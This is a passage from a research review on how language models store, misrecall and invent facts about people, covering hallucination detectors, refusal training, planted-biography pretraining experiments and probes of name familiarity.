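Wang and colleagues support these results with a proof about a much simpler model. Its inputs are points on a sphere, each labelled +1 or −1. In one part of the sphere, the location predicts the label 99% of the time, as a surname ending in "kov" might predict a Russian birthplace. Elsewhere the labels are coin flips, so a model can only memorise them one by one. The model's confidence is the absolute value of its output, and a detector flags every answer whose confidence is below a fixed threshold.

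A model that treats every point separately can memorise all the labels and output almost nothing for new points. This makes invented answers trivial to detect, but the model has learned no pattern. A heavily smoothed model learns the pattern but can't memorise the coin flips. The main theorem concerns a model that does both. Where the location predicts the label, its confidence for new points approaches 0.98 (0.99 − 0.01), so any threshold below 0.98 fails to filter out its guesses.

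The proof uses kernel regression, a method that approximates very wide neural networks. It has a gap, because a model that fits every training label exactly has a confidence of 1 on points it has seen, so with enough data a threshold of 0.99 should separate seen from unseen points. The difference in confidence is probably too small to use in practice, and detection in the researchers' small networks got steadily worse as the predictable region grew. Guo and Li's theorem about limited memory also rules out a perfect threshold, but for a different reason.

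A more basic objection is that these guesses are mostly right. In the predictable region, 99% of the guesses about new points would be correct. Likewise, if ρ = 0.9, the birthplace suggested by the surname would be right about 90% of the time for a new person made by the same recipe. The experiment counts every specific answer about an unseen person as a hallucination. Such an answer is an invention, because the model has stored nothing about the person, but high confidence in it is reasonable. The experiment shows that confidence can't distinguish a remembered answer from a good guess, but it is weaker evidence about whether a detector can find false answers.

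Real names are this informative more often for some attributes than for others. A surname can be strong evidence of someone's nationality or first language, but hardly any surname predicts a university or an employer correctly nine times out of ten. But real questions contain other clues, such as a profession, a country or a period, which together could make one answer look very likely, even for the people for whom it is wrong.

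### From surnames to Wikipedia articles

To look for the same effect in real models, Wang and colleagues used SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They tested GPT-5, DeepSeek V3 and two smaller open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Nobody can set ρ for real facts, so they used shared Wikipedia articles as a substitute. They asked each question ten times, took the most common answer, and calculated its overlap with the people and things named in the question:

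overlap = articles that mention both / articles that mention at least one

The researchers sorted the questions into five groups by overlap. With more overlap, the models rated their own confidence higher and repeated the same answer more often. They also ran the five detectors on the two smaller models, and all five did worse as overlap rose. In the group with the most overlap, most detectors were barely better than chance.

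When asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020, the model named the Association for Computing Machinery instead of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The overlap between "computer scientist" and the wrong society was 0.0785, compared with 0.0099 for the right one. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model fell back on what is typical of computer scientists.

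However, overlap is a poor stand-in for ρ. Suppose ten articles mention a scientist, and all ten also mention a society that appears in 5,000 articles in total. The scientist's name then predicts the society perfectly, but the overlap is only 10/5,000, or 0.002. Overlap can also be high because many articles state the fact in question, which would give a model good reason to be confident. The groups may also differ in other ways, such as how well known their subjects are.

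The Adve case also differs from the surname experiment because the model may have misremembered a fact rather than invented one. Wang and colleagues think it highly likely that the correct fact was in the model's training data. The surname detectors had to find invented answers about people who were not in the training data. The real-world check supports the claim that strong associations make errors harder to detect, but it mixes errors with different causes.

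*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) supports the same claim with evidence from models' internal states. It distinguishes hallucinations that follow learned associations from those with no basis in the model's parameters. When an error follows a learned association, the model's internal states largely overlap with those for correct answers. The paper concludes that these states mainly reflect whether the model is drawing on something it has learned, not whether the answer is true.

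### What refusal training does to recall

Instead of flagging answers afterwards, a developer can train the model to abstain. Wang and colleagues added questions about unseen people to the fine-tuning data, with "I don't know" as the answer. They then tested models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters on seen people who had not been asked about in fine-tuning, and on other unseen people with similar names.

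As ρ rose, the models answered fewer questions about seen people correctly and abstained less often on unseen people. Larger models did no better. In more detailed tests on a mid-sized model, almost all the correct answers lost on seen people became "I don't know" rather than wrong answers. Refusal training had therefore stopped the model from giving facts it could otherwise have given, while it still invented answers about unseen people.

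We would expect this if the model relied on surnames. When the surname is enough to predict most answers, pretraining does little to make the model link facts to the full name, as was the case with biographies in a fixed order. Refusal training then links "I don't know" to the same surnames that are paired with answers elsewhere. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

Even at ρ = 0, training the model to abstain on some attributes of unseen people did not make it abstain on the others. It seems to have learned separately, for each kind of question, which names to answer with "I don't know". If it had learned that it had no information about a person, it should have abstained on all six attributes.

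### Answers borrowed from unfamiliar examples

*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) explains in general terms what a model learns from fine-tuning examples it has no knowledge about. The model can't easily learn the individual answers, but it can lower its loss by learning what answers to such questions look like. The best it can do is a "blind guess", the one set of probabilities that gives the lowest total loss over all the unfamiliar examples. With ordinary fine-tuning, these probabilities match how often each answer occurs in those examples, which is also the prediction behind the no-knowledge baseline. Kang and colleagues predicted that a model would make this guess whenever a new question was unfamiliar.

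One experiment tested this with two training runs of Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions with the options A to D. In both runs, the correct answers to familiar training questions were spread evenly over the four letters. In the first run, the answers to unfamiliar training questions were also spread evenly. In the second, half of them were B and half were C. On familiar test questions, both models favoured the correct letter. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model moved towards equal probabilities for all four letters, and the second moved towards an even split between B and C.

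The experiment that matters most for abstention used trivia questions. The researchers sampled 12 answers to each question from the pretrained model and counted the wrong ones to measure how unfamiliar it was. They then fine-tuned three models:

| Answers in the fine-tuning data | Behaviour on unfamiliar test questions |
|---|---|
| The correct answer to every question | More and more wrong answers |
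| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions, the correct answer for the rest | More and more "I don't know" |
| The same number of "I don't know" answers, placed at random | No change in how often it abstains |

The last two models were trained on the same number of "I don't know" examples, so that number can't explain the difference. A model learns when to abstain only if "I don't know" is paired with questions that this particular model can't answer. A list made for another model, with other gaps in its knowledge, would make that pattern harder to learn.

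Rewards work in a similar way. In reinforcement learning, the model tries out answers and receives a score for each. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a correct answer and took away 3 for a wrong one. A guess with probability p of being right then earns on average

2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3

When the model lost 3 points for abstaining, the same as for a wrong answer, any chance of being right made a guess worthwhile, and it guessed on unfamiliar questions. With no penalty for abstaining, a guess raised the expected score only if that chance was above 0.6, and the model increasingly abstained.

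For longer texts, another model, called a reward model, usually has to score the answers, and it can also be wrong about unfamiliar subjects. Kang and colleagues trained a cautious reward model on samples from the same pretrained model it was built on, so most of the unfamiliar examples contained errors and received low scores. The share of true statements in generated biographies was 47% after ordinary fine-tuning, 53% with a standard reward model and 64% with the cautious one.

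This account counts a question as unfamiliar if the model answers it wrongly, but the cause may be misrecall, since a model can fail to produce a fact it has stored, as the *Inside-Out* probes showed. Training the model to answer "I don't know" in these cases teaches it to abstain where a better question or a little more training might have brought out the answer. With invented people, the developer can choose questions whose answers the model cannot have stored.

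### Teaching the facts before the skill

Liu, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning*, use invented people to make models more accurate about real ones. Fine-tuning on facts the model hasn't stored rewards it for producing answers without knowledge. Their method, Prereq-Tune, teaches the model those facts beforehand. It uses two LoRA modules, which developers can attach to a model or remove:

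1. Invent a person, such as Avery Linwood, and write each fact about the person in several wordings.
2. Train a knowledge module on these facts while the original model stays fixed.
3. Freeze the knowledge module. With it attached, train a skill module to answer questions or write biographies using the same facts.
4. Remove the knowledge module and use the original model with the skill module alone.

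In step 3, the model already has every fact it needs, so it can get the answers right by retrieving them. The skill module is meant to learn this retrieval and apply it to facts from the original pretraining once the invented ones are gone.

A stronger version uses several knowledge modules with different facts about the same people. One might contain only Linwood's birth year and another only the birthplace. The request is always the same ("Generate a biography for Avery Linwood"), but the correct biography depends on which module is attached, so the skill module can't succeed by memorising a response to the name. The people must be invented, because removing a module doesn't remove what the original model has learned about a real person.

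Liu and colleagues tested the method with Llama 3 8B. To generate biographies and medical texts, they trained models with the stronger version of the method, using only invented data. For short answers, they used the basic version with a mixture of invented and real data.

| Training method | True claims in biographies | True claims in medical texts | Correct short answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on real data | 32.7% | 69.9% | 46.4% |
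| Fine-tuning on well-known subjects only | 41.2% | 65.9% | 45.3% |
| Prereq-Tune's data without the knowledge modules | 15.4% | 64.4% | 45.0% |
| Prereq-Tune | 45.3% | 74.4% | 47.9% |

The comparison between the last two rows is the most informative. Without the knowledge modules, the invented data made the model much worse, so the order of learning accounts for the gain. The improvement on short answers is small.

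Part of the improvement in biographies comes from writing less. Prereq-Tune made 16.0 claims per biography, compared with 20.8 for ordinary fine-tuning. That works out to roughly 7 true claims for each method, but about 9 false claims for Prereq-Tune and 14 for ordinary fine-tuning. Prereq-Tune was still the most accurate when the researchers varied the length of the texts. Length also affects the earlier result with cautious rewards. Liu and colleagues report that the original model from that study made only 2.7 claims per text, and that the same method reached 33.2% accuracy at 20.9 claims per text.

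To check whether the skill module relies on stored facts, Liu and colleagues trained two new knowledge modules that contradict each other. The invented person Mira Telka is an astrophysicist in one and an architect in the other. The skill module's training had included neither these modules nor the people in them.

| Knowledge module attached | Answers matching version 1 | Answers matching version 2 |
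|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 94.8% | 6.9% |
| Version 2 | 13.2% | 95.4% |
| None | 15.5% | 5.2% |

Swapping the module changed the answers, which is strong evidence that they came from it. Without a module, the model did about as well as one trained only on real data (14.9% and 5.2%), so its correct answers were probably lucky guesses. It still gave specific answers about people it had never seen, so learning to use stored facts does not by itself teach a model to say "I don't know" when it has none.

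Liu and colleagues taught a model to abstain by leaving a fact out of one version of the data and making "I don't know" the correct answer there, so the same question has a real answer with one module and "I don't know" with another. This worked slightly better than standard refusal training. On questions the model could answer, correct answers rose from 53.2% to 54.9%, and mistaken abstentions fell from 35.5% to 33.6%. On questions it couldn't answer, abstentions rose from 85.3% to 85.6%.

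In principle, this design addresses the problem with surnames, because nothing in the name indicates whether the model should abstain. Running it on biographies with a high ρ would show whether it helps in practice.

### Does the model recognise the name?

Teaching models to say "I don't know" would be easier if they already represented the difference between familiar and unfamiliar names. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found that some do, using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal state into many components, only a few of which are active at a time. In Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, some components were active almost only for familiar names and others almost only for unfamiliar ones. The same components distinguished familiar from unfamiliar basketball players, films, cities and songs. One of the components for unfamiliar names was active for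 "Michael Joordan" but not for "Michael Jordan".

These components influence whether the model abstains. When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" component in Gemma 2 2B, the model refused nearly every question about unfamiliar subjects, and the change could also make it refuse a question about a famous player. Removing the component made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the "known" component made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had previously declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

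The "unknown" component also reduced attention to the name in the layers that normally retrieve facts about it. This suggests that if the component activates for a name the model knows, it could cause a misrecall by stopping the model from retrieving facts it has stored.

Ferrando and colleagues did not know what the models had seen in training, so they called a subject known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and unknown if it got all of them wrong. They acknowledge that a model could guess some attributes, or fail to recall them despite knowing the subject. Their "unknown" group may therefore include people whose facts the model had stored but couldn't retrieve.

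In 2026, Srinivas and colleagues studied the Pythia models, whose training text anyone can search, which makes it easier to check which names the models had seen. They trained linear probes to tell real names from invented ones using the model's internal state at the end of the name. In models with more than 2 billion parameters, the probes' AUROC was above 0.90. It was lowest for questions about where people were born or died, which were also the questions whose invented names occurred most often in the training text.

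The models made little use of this information. They favored a specific place over a vaguer but correct phrase such as "a region in his country", whether or not the name was real. Pythia models have had no post-training, so they had not been trained to give vaguer answers about unfamiliar people.

A probe might only detect that a name looks made up. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) addressed this by including obscure real names. It tested four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters on four kinds of subject, each with 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names. Linear probes separated famous from invented names with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. A simpler measure, of how widely activity is spread inside the model, separated famous from obscure real names with an AUROC of 0.96 to 1.00.

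With so few names, choosing the best layer can produce an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.74 by chance, but the results were far above that. Brzezinka assumed that the famous people appeared often in the models' training text but did not count how often.

The models abstained even less often than their internal states would have allowed. In 2,520 answers about athletes, they refused twice and hedged once.

A model can be made to abstain more often without improving its judgement. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, compared pairs of questions that differ only in whether the subject is real, such as a real novel and an invented one. They used the average difference in Qwen3-4B's internal states to compute a direction that increases abstention when added and reduces it when subtracted. Adding it also made the model refuse questions about real subjects. Directions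 computed from ambiguous questions and from harmful requests had some of the same effects, so the direction seems to partly reflect a general tendency to decline rather than what the model has stored.

### What the detectors tell apart

An ideal detector would separate three groups: people in the training data about whom the model answers correctly, people in the training data whose facts the model has stored but can't retrieve, and people not in the training data. Existing tests divide people into different groups.

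| Test | What the detector had to separate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Seen people from unseen people | Falls sharply as ρ rises |
| Srinivas and colleagues | Real names from invented names | Above 0.90 in the larger models |
| Brzezinka | Famous names from invented names | 0.99–1.00 |
| Brzezinka | Right from wrong answers about famous athletes | At best 0.93, inconsistent between models |
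| Ferrando and colleagues | Right from wrong answers, refusals excluded | 0.73 |

Recognising a name is clearly easier than predicting whether the answer will be right. The smallest Polish model did not answer fully correctly about any of the 42 famous athletes, but a probe could still tell their names from invented ones almost perfectly. So a detector can tell people the model has never seen from people it has seen but gets wrong, at least when the people it has seen are famous.

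A model may recognise an athlete's name without having stored the fact in question, so name recognition alone can't be used to detect misrecall. *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (2025) also distinguishes an unknown name from an unknown or forgotten fact. It reports that before a model answers, it carries a signal of whether it will recall a particular fact correctly. The signal predicts whether recall will succeed, but a failure could mean either that the model hasn't stored the fact or that it can't retrieve it.

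Tests of whether a model has stored a fact usually need the correct answer. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) gives a model the first token of the right answer and checks whether it can complete it. As a control, it also supplies the first tokens of equally plausible wrong answers. The control is essential for closed lists like those in bioS, where a model could complete "Prince" to "Princeton" without having stored anything about the person. The test can help researchers classify errors, but a user who doesn't know the answer can't apply it. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) also sorts errors by cause only afterwards, and warns that its labels don't identify a unique mechanism inside the model.

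None of these detectors has therefore been shown to separate misrecall from invention when the names are equally familiar. Invented biographies would allow a direct test. Researchers could leave the university out of half of the biographies and write the other half so that the model stores the university but can't give it when asked, as in the basic version of bioS. All the names would appear equally often. Researchers could then train a probe on some of these people, using only the model's state after the question, and test it on the rest. If it could tell the two halves apart, it would be detecting the stored fact and not just the name.

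## What happens when invented facts are mixed into ordinary training text?

Many of the clearest results about storage and extraction come from small models trained on nothing but invented biographies. Ordinary training differs in at least five ways, any of which could change the results:

- The prose varies. A bioS biography gives each fact its own sentence, while a web page may spread a fact over several paragraphs or only imply it.
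- Other knowledge competes for the same parameters. A model trained on web text also has to learn grammar, programming languages and a vast number of other facts.
- Attributes go together. Real people's attributes are linked, while bioS assigns most of them at random.
- Exposure is uneven. Invented people usually appear equally often and at short intervals, while a real person may appear on one page among trillions of tokens.
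- Training continues after pretraining. Post-training changes when a model guesses and when it abstains.

Several groups have restored some of these conditions while still keeping track of what each model saw. None has restored all five.

### What one exposure adds

An early example is *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* by Chang, Park and colleagues (2024). They took copies of OLMo, an open model with 1 or 7 billion parameters, after about 170 billion, 500 billion or 1.5 trillion tokens of training. They then continued pretraining these copies on ordinary text, adding 120 passages that GPT-4 had written about fictional subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars.

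Forty passages appeared once. Another 40 appeared ten times in identical words, and the last 40 appeared ten times in different wordings. The exposures were 100 training steps apart, and each step covered about 4 million tokens. The researchers tracked the probability that the model gave to the last words of sentences copied from a passage, of paraphrases of those sentences, and of new sentences that combined several of the passage's facts.

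After each exposure, the probability of the right words rose over the next few steps, then fell as training moved on to other text. A model therefore acquires a fact through many small gains, each partly lost before the next. The gains were largest for copied sentences and smallest for sentences that combined facts. Repeating identical words produced bigger gains than rewording, but the model lost those gains faster. About 1,000 steps after the last exposure, the remaining gains were similar for repeated and reworded passages.

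The losses followed a simple pattern. Between t₁ and t₂ steps after the peak,

share of the gain lost ≈ a × log₁₀(t₂ / t₁)

For copied sentences in the middle copy of the 7-billion-parameter model, a was 0.25 with identical repetition and 0.21 with rewording. Each tenfold increase in the number of steps removed about a quarter of the original gain in the first case and a fifth in the second. Extending the lines to zero suggests that the gain would disappear after about 105 billion tokens with identical repetition and 234 billion with rewording. For paraphrased sentences, both extended lines reach zero at about 90 billion tokens.

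Chang and colleagues infer that there is a "learnability threshold". If a model completely loses the gain from one exposure to a fact before the next, the gains never add up, however long training lasts. This would explain why models know so little about rarely mentioned subjects, but the evidence is indirect. The researchers tracked forgetting for only about 1,500 steps, or 6 billion tokens, and extrapolated far beyond that to estimate when the gain reaches zero. The estimate also depends heavily on the training settings. For copied sentences, it fell from 105 billion tokens to about 3 billion when each step used a sixteenth as much text. Small experiments may therefore exaggerate how quickly large models forget.

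Zucchet and colleagues found a plateau in which their model needed several exposures to each person before it learned anything about individuals. OLMo, by contrast, gained from the first exposure, and gained more from it than from later ones. This difference fits their explanation that a model must first develop the attention patterns for looking up facts. OLMo had probably already done so, since copies with more pretraining gained no more per exposure than copies with less.

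Chang and colleagues measured only probabilities, so their results don't show whether OLMo could have answered a question about the Martian government or what it would have invented instead. They also trained OLMo on all 120 passages, with no unseen passages for comparison, so they can't rule out that some of the gain came from learning how such passages are written.

### When the share of biographies is too small

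Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found that a model may learn nothing about individuals even after thousands of exposures. They trained models from scratch on a mixture of invented biographies and FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of web pages. The biographies follow the bioS recipe, giving five attributes for each person, using the full name in every sentence, and changing the wording and sentence order each time. The test was easy because the model only had to complete a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", in wording it had seen in training.

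Three runs of a model with 70 million parameters show the effect of the web text. The model saw the same 320,000 people about 400 times each in every run, and only the amount of web text differed:

| Share of biographies in the training text | Total training text | Correct completions |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 billion tokens | 87.1% |
| 40% | 32 billion tokens | 39.7% |
| 20% | 64 billion tokens | 0.5% |

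Random guessing would score 0.44%, so in the last run the model had learned essentially nothing about individuals from 400 exposures. Gu and colleagues then extended training at the 20% share until the model had seen each biography about 3,000 times, but accuracy stayed near zero. A model with 410 million parameters, trained on biographies of 1.28 million people, also scored near zero when biographies made up 30% of the text or less, but reached 80% when they made up 40%.

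Model size matters in the same way. With the share of invented facts held constant, accuracy stayed near zero as the models grew from 14 million parameters, then jumped to above 60% once they passed a certain size. The smaller the share, the larger the model had to be. Shorter training runs of models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters showed a similar threshold for the share.

Limited model capacity can't explain this. The 320,000 biographies contain about 18 million bits by the counting method in Part 3.3 of *Physics of Language Models*, while a model with 70 million parameters could hold about 140 million at 2 bits per parameter. The same model stored most of the biographies when it was trained with less web text.

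### How the model divides its capacity

Gu and colleagues compare the model to someone packing a knapsack. To get the lowest total loss, the model should use each unit of capacity where it reduces the loss most. All the invented people appear equally often, so each unit used on their biographies reduces the loss by the same amount. Each additional unit used on web text reduces the loss by less, because the first units capture common patterns and later ones capture rarer patterns.

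Suppose the first four units of capacity used for web text would reduce the loss by 10, 7, 5 and 3 points, while each unit used for biographies would reduce it by 4. A model with three units should use them all for web text and store no biographies. A larger model should use its fourth and all further units for biographies until it has stored them all. This explains why accuracy rises so suddenly. If the biographies were half as common, each unit used for them would reduce the loss by only about 2 points, and a model with four units would still store none.

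In the full theory, the loss on web text falls with capacity M as a power law with exponent α. A fact is then worth storing only if its frequency in the whole training text is above a threshold:

threshold frequency ∝ 1 / M^(α + 1)

To test this, Gu and colleagues trained models on text that was 1% biographies of invented people, some of whom appeared much more often than others. They predicted an exponent of 1.283 from the loss on web text and measured 1.152. The measured exponent implies that a model ten times as large can learn facts about 14 times as rare. They found a similar relationship for real facts in the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, using Wikipedia page views in place of frequency. Page views are only a rough guide to how often a fact appears in training, and the slope differed between families.

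How often each fact appears matters more than the total amount of biographical text. When biographies of all 1.28 million people made up 20% of the training text, the 410-million-parameter model's accuracy was 0.4%. When the researchers removed half of the people at random and kept the share at 20%, each remaining person appeared twice as often and accuracy rose to 37.5%. When they kept 62.5% of the people, accuracy was only 1.2%.

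The theory describes an ideal learner, and experiments can't show that a real model would never learn the facts. As the share of biographies in the training text fell, the training needed to reach 40% accuracy grew at least exponentially. A fact below the threshold may therefore be learnable, but only with far more training than is practical.

### Exposed to a fact, but never storing it

These runs show why an error isn't necessarily a misrecall just because the model has seen the correct fact. The 410-million-parameter model scored 0.00% when trained on web text alone and 0.42% when biographies made up 20% of the text, which is about what random guessing would give. It had apparently learned which universities and employers the biographies mention, but not which ones belong to whom. If such a model names the wrong university for Howell, the answer is an invention, even after hundreds of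 exposures. Under Ravichander and colleagues' classification, it would still be an incorrect recollection.

Gu and colleagues do not report using a probe, which might still find traces of the correct answers. But completing a familiar sentence is among the easiest tests of whether a model has stored a fact, and the loss, which can reveal partial knowledge, showed the same sudden change as accuracy. It therefore seems unlikely that the model had stored much that it could not produce.

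The finding also limits how far the estimate of 2 bits per parameter applies to ordinary models. The estimate measures how much a model can store when facts are nearly all it has to learn. When web text is mixed in, the model may use almost none of that capacity for a particular set of facts. This supports Guo and Li's argument that regular patterns in language leave less memory for rare facts than one would expect from the parameter count.

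Gu and colleagues acknowledge that a sudden jump would be harder to see in real training text. The facts in a collection such as Wikipedia differ in frequency and difficulty, so each may have its own threshold. As a model grows, it would cross these thresholds gradually, so its overall accuracy could rise smoothly even if it learns each fact abruptly.

### Biographies planted in full pretraining runs

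The Hubble models, which have 1 or 8 billion parameters and saw planted biographies up to 256 times, allow a test closer to normal conditions. How much Wei and colleagues could recover depended on how much of the biography the prompt contained. For the university of an invented woman called Dora Sloan, they used three kinds of prompt:

- The full prefix gives everything that comes before the university in the biography, including Sloan's country and birthplace.
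- The intro prefix gives only the name and the country.
- The name-only prompt is "Dora Sloan is an alumni of".

The models either wrote the answer or chose the most probable of several candidates. For the choice test, a fourth prompt also included the part of the biography that came after the university. With the most informative prompts, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens was right nearly 100% of the time after only 16 exposures. Accuracy was much lower when the prompt gave only the name.

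Allen-Zhu and Li found the same weakness in models trained only on biographies in a fixed order, so ordinary text around the biographies doesn't remove it. Varied wording also helped here. Wei and colleagues trained another 8-billion-parameter model on paraphrased biographies, and at high numbers of exposures it did better on name-only prompts than the model trained on exact copies. Testing with only the full prefix would therefore overestimate how many facts the model can give when asked a question.

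With the same number of exposures, models trained on 500 billion tokens also generally remembered less than those trained on 100 billion. The number of exposures alone is therefore not enough to predict whether a model stores a fact.

Hubble's results are compatible with those of Gu and colleagues, whose models learned nothing even when biographies made up a much larger share of the text. Hubble's model has 8 billion parameters, over 100 times as many as their smallest failing model in the table, which has 70 million. Hubble's sixteen exposures in 100 billion tokens are about one every 6 billion, while the 70-million-parameter model failed with one every 160 million. Hubble's facts were therefore roughly 40 times as rare, and by the measured power law, a model over 100 times as large should be able to learn facts more than 200 times as rare. The full prefix also makes Hubble's test easier.

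To study forgetting, Wei and colleagues also ran Hubble experiments in which they planted the texts during only part of the training of models with 1 billion parameters. When all exposures fell in the first quarter of training, the final model did not retain the texts, although copies saved earlier in training did. When all exposures fell in the last quarter, the final model retained more than when exposures were spread throughout training.

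This roughly agrees with the extrapolation by Chang and colleagues, who estimated that, for later copies of their 1-billion-parameter model, the gain for copied sentences would disappear after about 40 to 60 billion tokens when the text was repeated word for word. The Hubble model had 75 billion tokens of further training after the first quarter. The match is approximate because the two experiments used different texts, settings and numbers of exposures.

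The models may still have stored the facts they seemed to forget. Fine-tuning experiments have shown that facts can return after a collapse, and Wei and colleagues say their tests give only a lower limit on what the models memorised. Wrong answers about these facts could therefore be either misrecalls or inventions.

A single exposure to a passage may be almost undetectable from a model's loss. Wei and colleagues tested whether they could use the loss of the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens to distinguish planted passages from unplanted ones. For passages from little-read books, the AUROC was 0.54 after one exposure, barely above chance. It rose to 0.73 after 16 exposures and 0.996 after 64. These results are for whole passages rather than individual facts.

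A model can also remember one fact about a person without remembering the others. Models memorised occupations, email addresses and random identifiers differently from other attributes in the same biography. Researchers therefore have to test separately whether a model has stored each fact, even when all the facts appeared together and equally often.

The Hubble experiments thus confirm that recall depends on the prompt and qualify the idea that a fixed number of exposures is enough. They measure how often the models recover planted facts, but do not measure how confidently the models invent answers about people left out of the training text.

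### Learning a document without learning its facts

Hubble's main biographies still consist of template sentences. FictionalQA, the dataset by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, comes closer to the varied prose of the web. It includes documents about invented events and a structured fact sheet for each event. The researchers used these to compare two kinds of memory. They tested verbatim memory by giving a model the beginning of a document and checking whether it could reproduce the last 50 tokens exactly, and they tested usable knowledge by asking multiple-choice questions about the events.

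Models trained on the fact sheets, which were compact lists of facts, soon learned them almost perfectly, with a training loss near zero, but improved least on the questions. Models trained on the varied documents improved more on the questions, even before they could recite the documents.

This agrees with the bioS experiments, in which varied text made facts easier to extract. However, there were far fewer fact sheets than documents, so each sheet also appeared more often in training. Kirchenbauer and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison can't separate the effect of less variety from that of more repetition.

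Adding compact statements of facts can help a model learn more of them. Gu and colleagues added short entries with a name, birth date and occupation to a set of real Wikipedia biographies, keeping the total share of biographical text constant. When the entries had 30% as many tokens as the original biographies, the model learned about 20 times as many facts. The longer texts remained in the training data, and the entries made each fact appear more often.

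In FictionalQA, Kirchenbauer and colleagues left a third of the events out of training as a control. Their most important result is that accuracy on questions about these events rose almost as much as accuracy on questions about the events in the training text. Training on web text alone produced no such improvement, so the models must have learned something from the invented documents that helped with events they had never seen. It may have been GPT-4o's style of writing fictional facts, or details that recur across events. The researchers suspect that their documents overlap more than they intended.

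Suppose training raises accuracy from 30% to 50% on questions about seen events and from 30% to 45% on questions about unseen ones. Because accuracy also rose 15 points on the unseen events, only about 5 of the 20 points gained on the seen events depend on having seen them. Comparing accuracy before and after training on the seen events alone would therefore overstate the gain in factual knowledge. With realistic text, researchers can't calculate the no-knowledge baseline as they can for bioS, so they have to measure it on unseen material made in the same way.

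Kirchenbauer and colleagues also checked whether the invented documents damaged the models' knowledge of real facts. The models became worse at predicting the answers to real trivia questions, but so did a model trained on web text alone. The experiment therefore gives no clear evidence that the invented documents caused the loss. This result doesn't contradict the heavy damage that Gekhman and colleagues found, because they fine-tuned their model directly on questions and answers, while Kirchenbauer and colleagues put the new facts in documents that made up 5% of the training text.

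Apertus's developers planted their fictional documents in the pretraining data, so researchers can study them in a model that learned them together with everything else. FictionalQA's own experiments add fictional documents only after ordinary pretraining.

### Abstaining on subjects outside the training text

The studies with planted facts reveal little about abstention, because they mostly test models that have not been trained as assistants. *It's All Training* (2026) describes models, from the company PleIAs and several universities, that were trained entirely on synthetic text. Other language models wrote almost 80 billion tokens of this text, mainly from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. It consists largely of questions and answers, so the models learn facts and how to behave as an assistant in a single stage. In a fifth of the question-and-answer examples about the articles, the right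 response is a refusal, a correction or a hedge.

These models have learned about real subjects, but researchers can search every sentence of their training text. The largest model has 13 billion parameters and uses about 1 billion of them for each token. To test abstention, the team asked it about 500 subjects of the source articles and 600 subjects of other Wikipedia articles. The two groups had similar page views and a similar share of subjects who were people. For comparison, the team asked the same questions of OLMoE, which was trained on web text and uses about as many parameters per token.

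| Subjects | New model abstains | Its claims that are correct | OLMoE abstains | Its claims that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the source articles | 19.8% | 81.8% | 0.8% | 82.7% |
| Left out of the source articles | 66.8% | 61.7% | 7.2% | 81.1% |
| Left out, and title never in the new model's training text | 74.2% | 55.2% | 11.9% | 77.5% |

The figures for correct claims cover only answers in which the model did not abstain, and only claims that the Wikipedia article confirmed or contradicted.

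The team included the last row because it found leakage. Other articles can still mention a subject whose own article was left out of the sources, and 298 of the 600 titles appeared somewhere in the training text. This count overstates the problem, since some titles are ordinary phrases and a title can appear without any fact about its subject. The most frequent match was "The 1", with 87,597 occurrences. When the team also searched for alternative titles, 240 subjects had no match, and the model abstained on 76.7% of those.

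The leakage therefore made the model look slightly less cautious than it was, and removing the affected subjects strengthened the result. But a search for titles can't detect every leak. A passage may state a fact about a subject without using its title, and the models that wrote the training text could have added facts from their own training. *It's All Training* reports that the answers were based on source passages, which should limit such additions but can't rule them out.

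The difference from OLMoE is weak evidence that synthetic training teaches better judgement. OLMoE's training data probably covered many of the 600 subjects, so abstaining was less often warranted, and most of its checkable claims about them were correct. The new model's behaviour on the two groups of subjects is more informative. It abstained more than three times as often when a subject's article was missing from its sources. So a model can learn, at least on average, to respond differently to subjects its training covered and subjects it did not.

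This result qualifies Zucchet and colleagues' finding that models give overconfident answers about people they have never seen. Their model was trained without examples of refusal, while a fifth of the relevant examples here taught the model not to give a straightforward answer. The refusals are a plausible cause of the difference, but the team did not report results for a version trained without them.

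The model also made errors both when it abstained and when it answered. It abstained on a fifth of the subjects in its source articles, though it may have stored facts about them. When it answered about subjects left out of the sources, the Wikipedia article supported 27% of its claims, contradicted 17%, and did neither for the rest. The model may have inferred some of the supported claims from the title, which often shows what kind of thing a subject is.

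The models also learned from the training text to mark steps in their reasoning as certain or uncertain. For the largest model, the average share of supported claims was 50% when marks of certainty dominated and 41% when marks of uncertainty did, so the marks separate good answers from bad ones only weakly. In the smallest model, with 56 million parameters, they made no difference to accuracy.

These results come from a model that learned facts and refusals together. Most assistants first learn facts from web text and only later learn when to refuse, so the experiment does not test whether that later training can teach a model to refuse when it has not stored the answer and to respond when it has.

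## Do today's large models fail in the same ways?

Outsiders can't search the training text of the largest models, so they can only use a model's answers to infer what it has stored. Calderon and colleagues built WikiProfile for this purpose. It tests each fact both in the passage where the model probably read it and in ordinary questions.

### The same fact with and without its article

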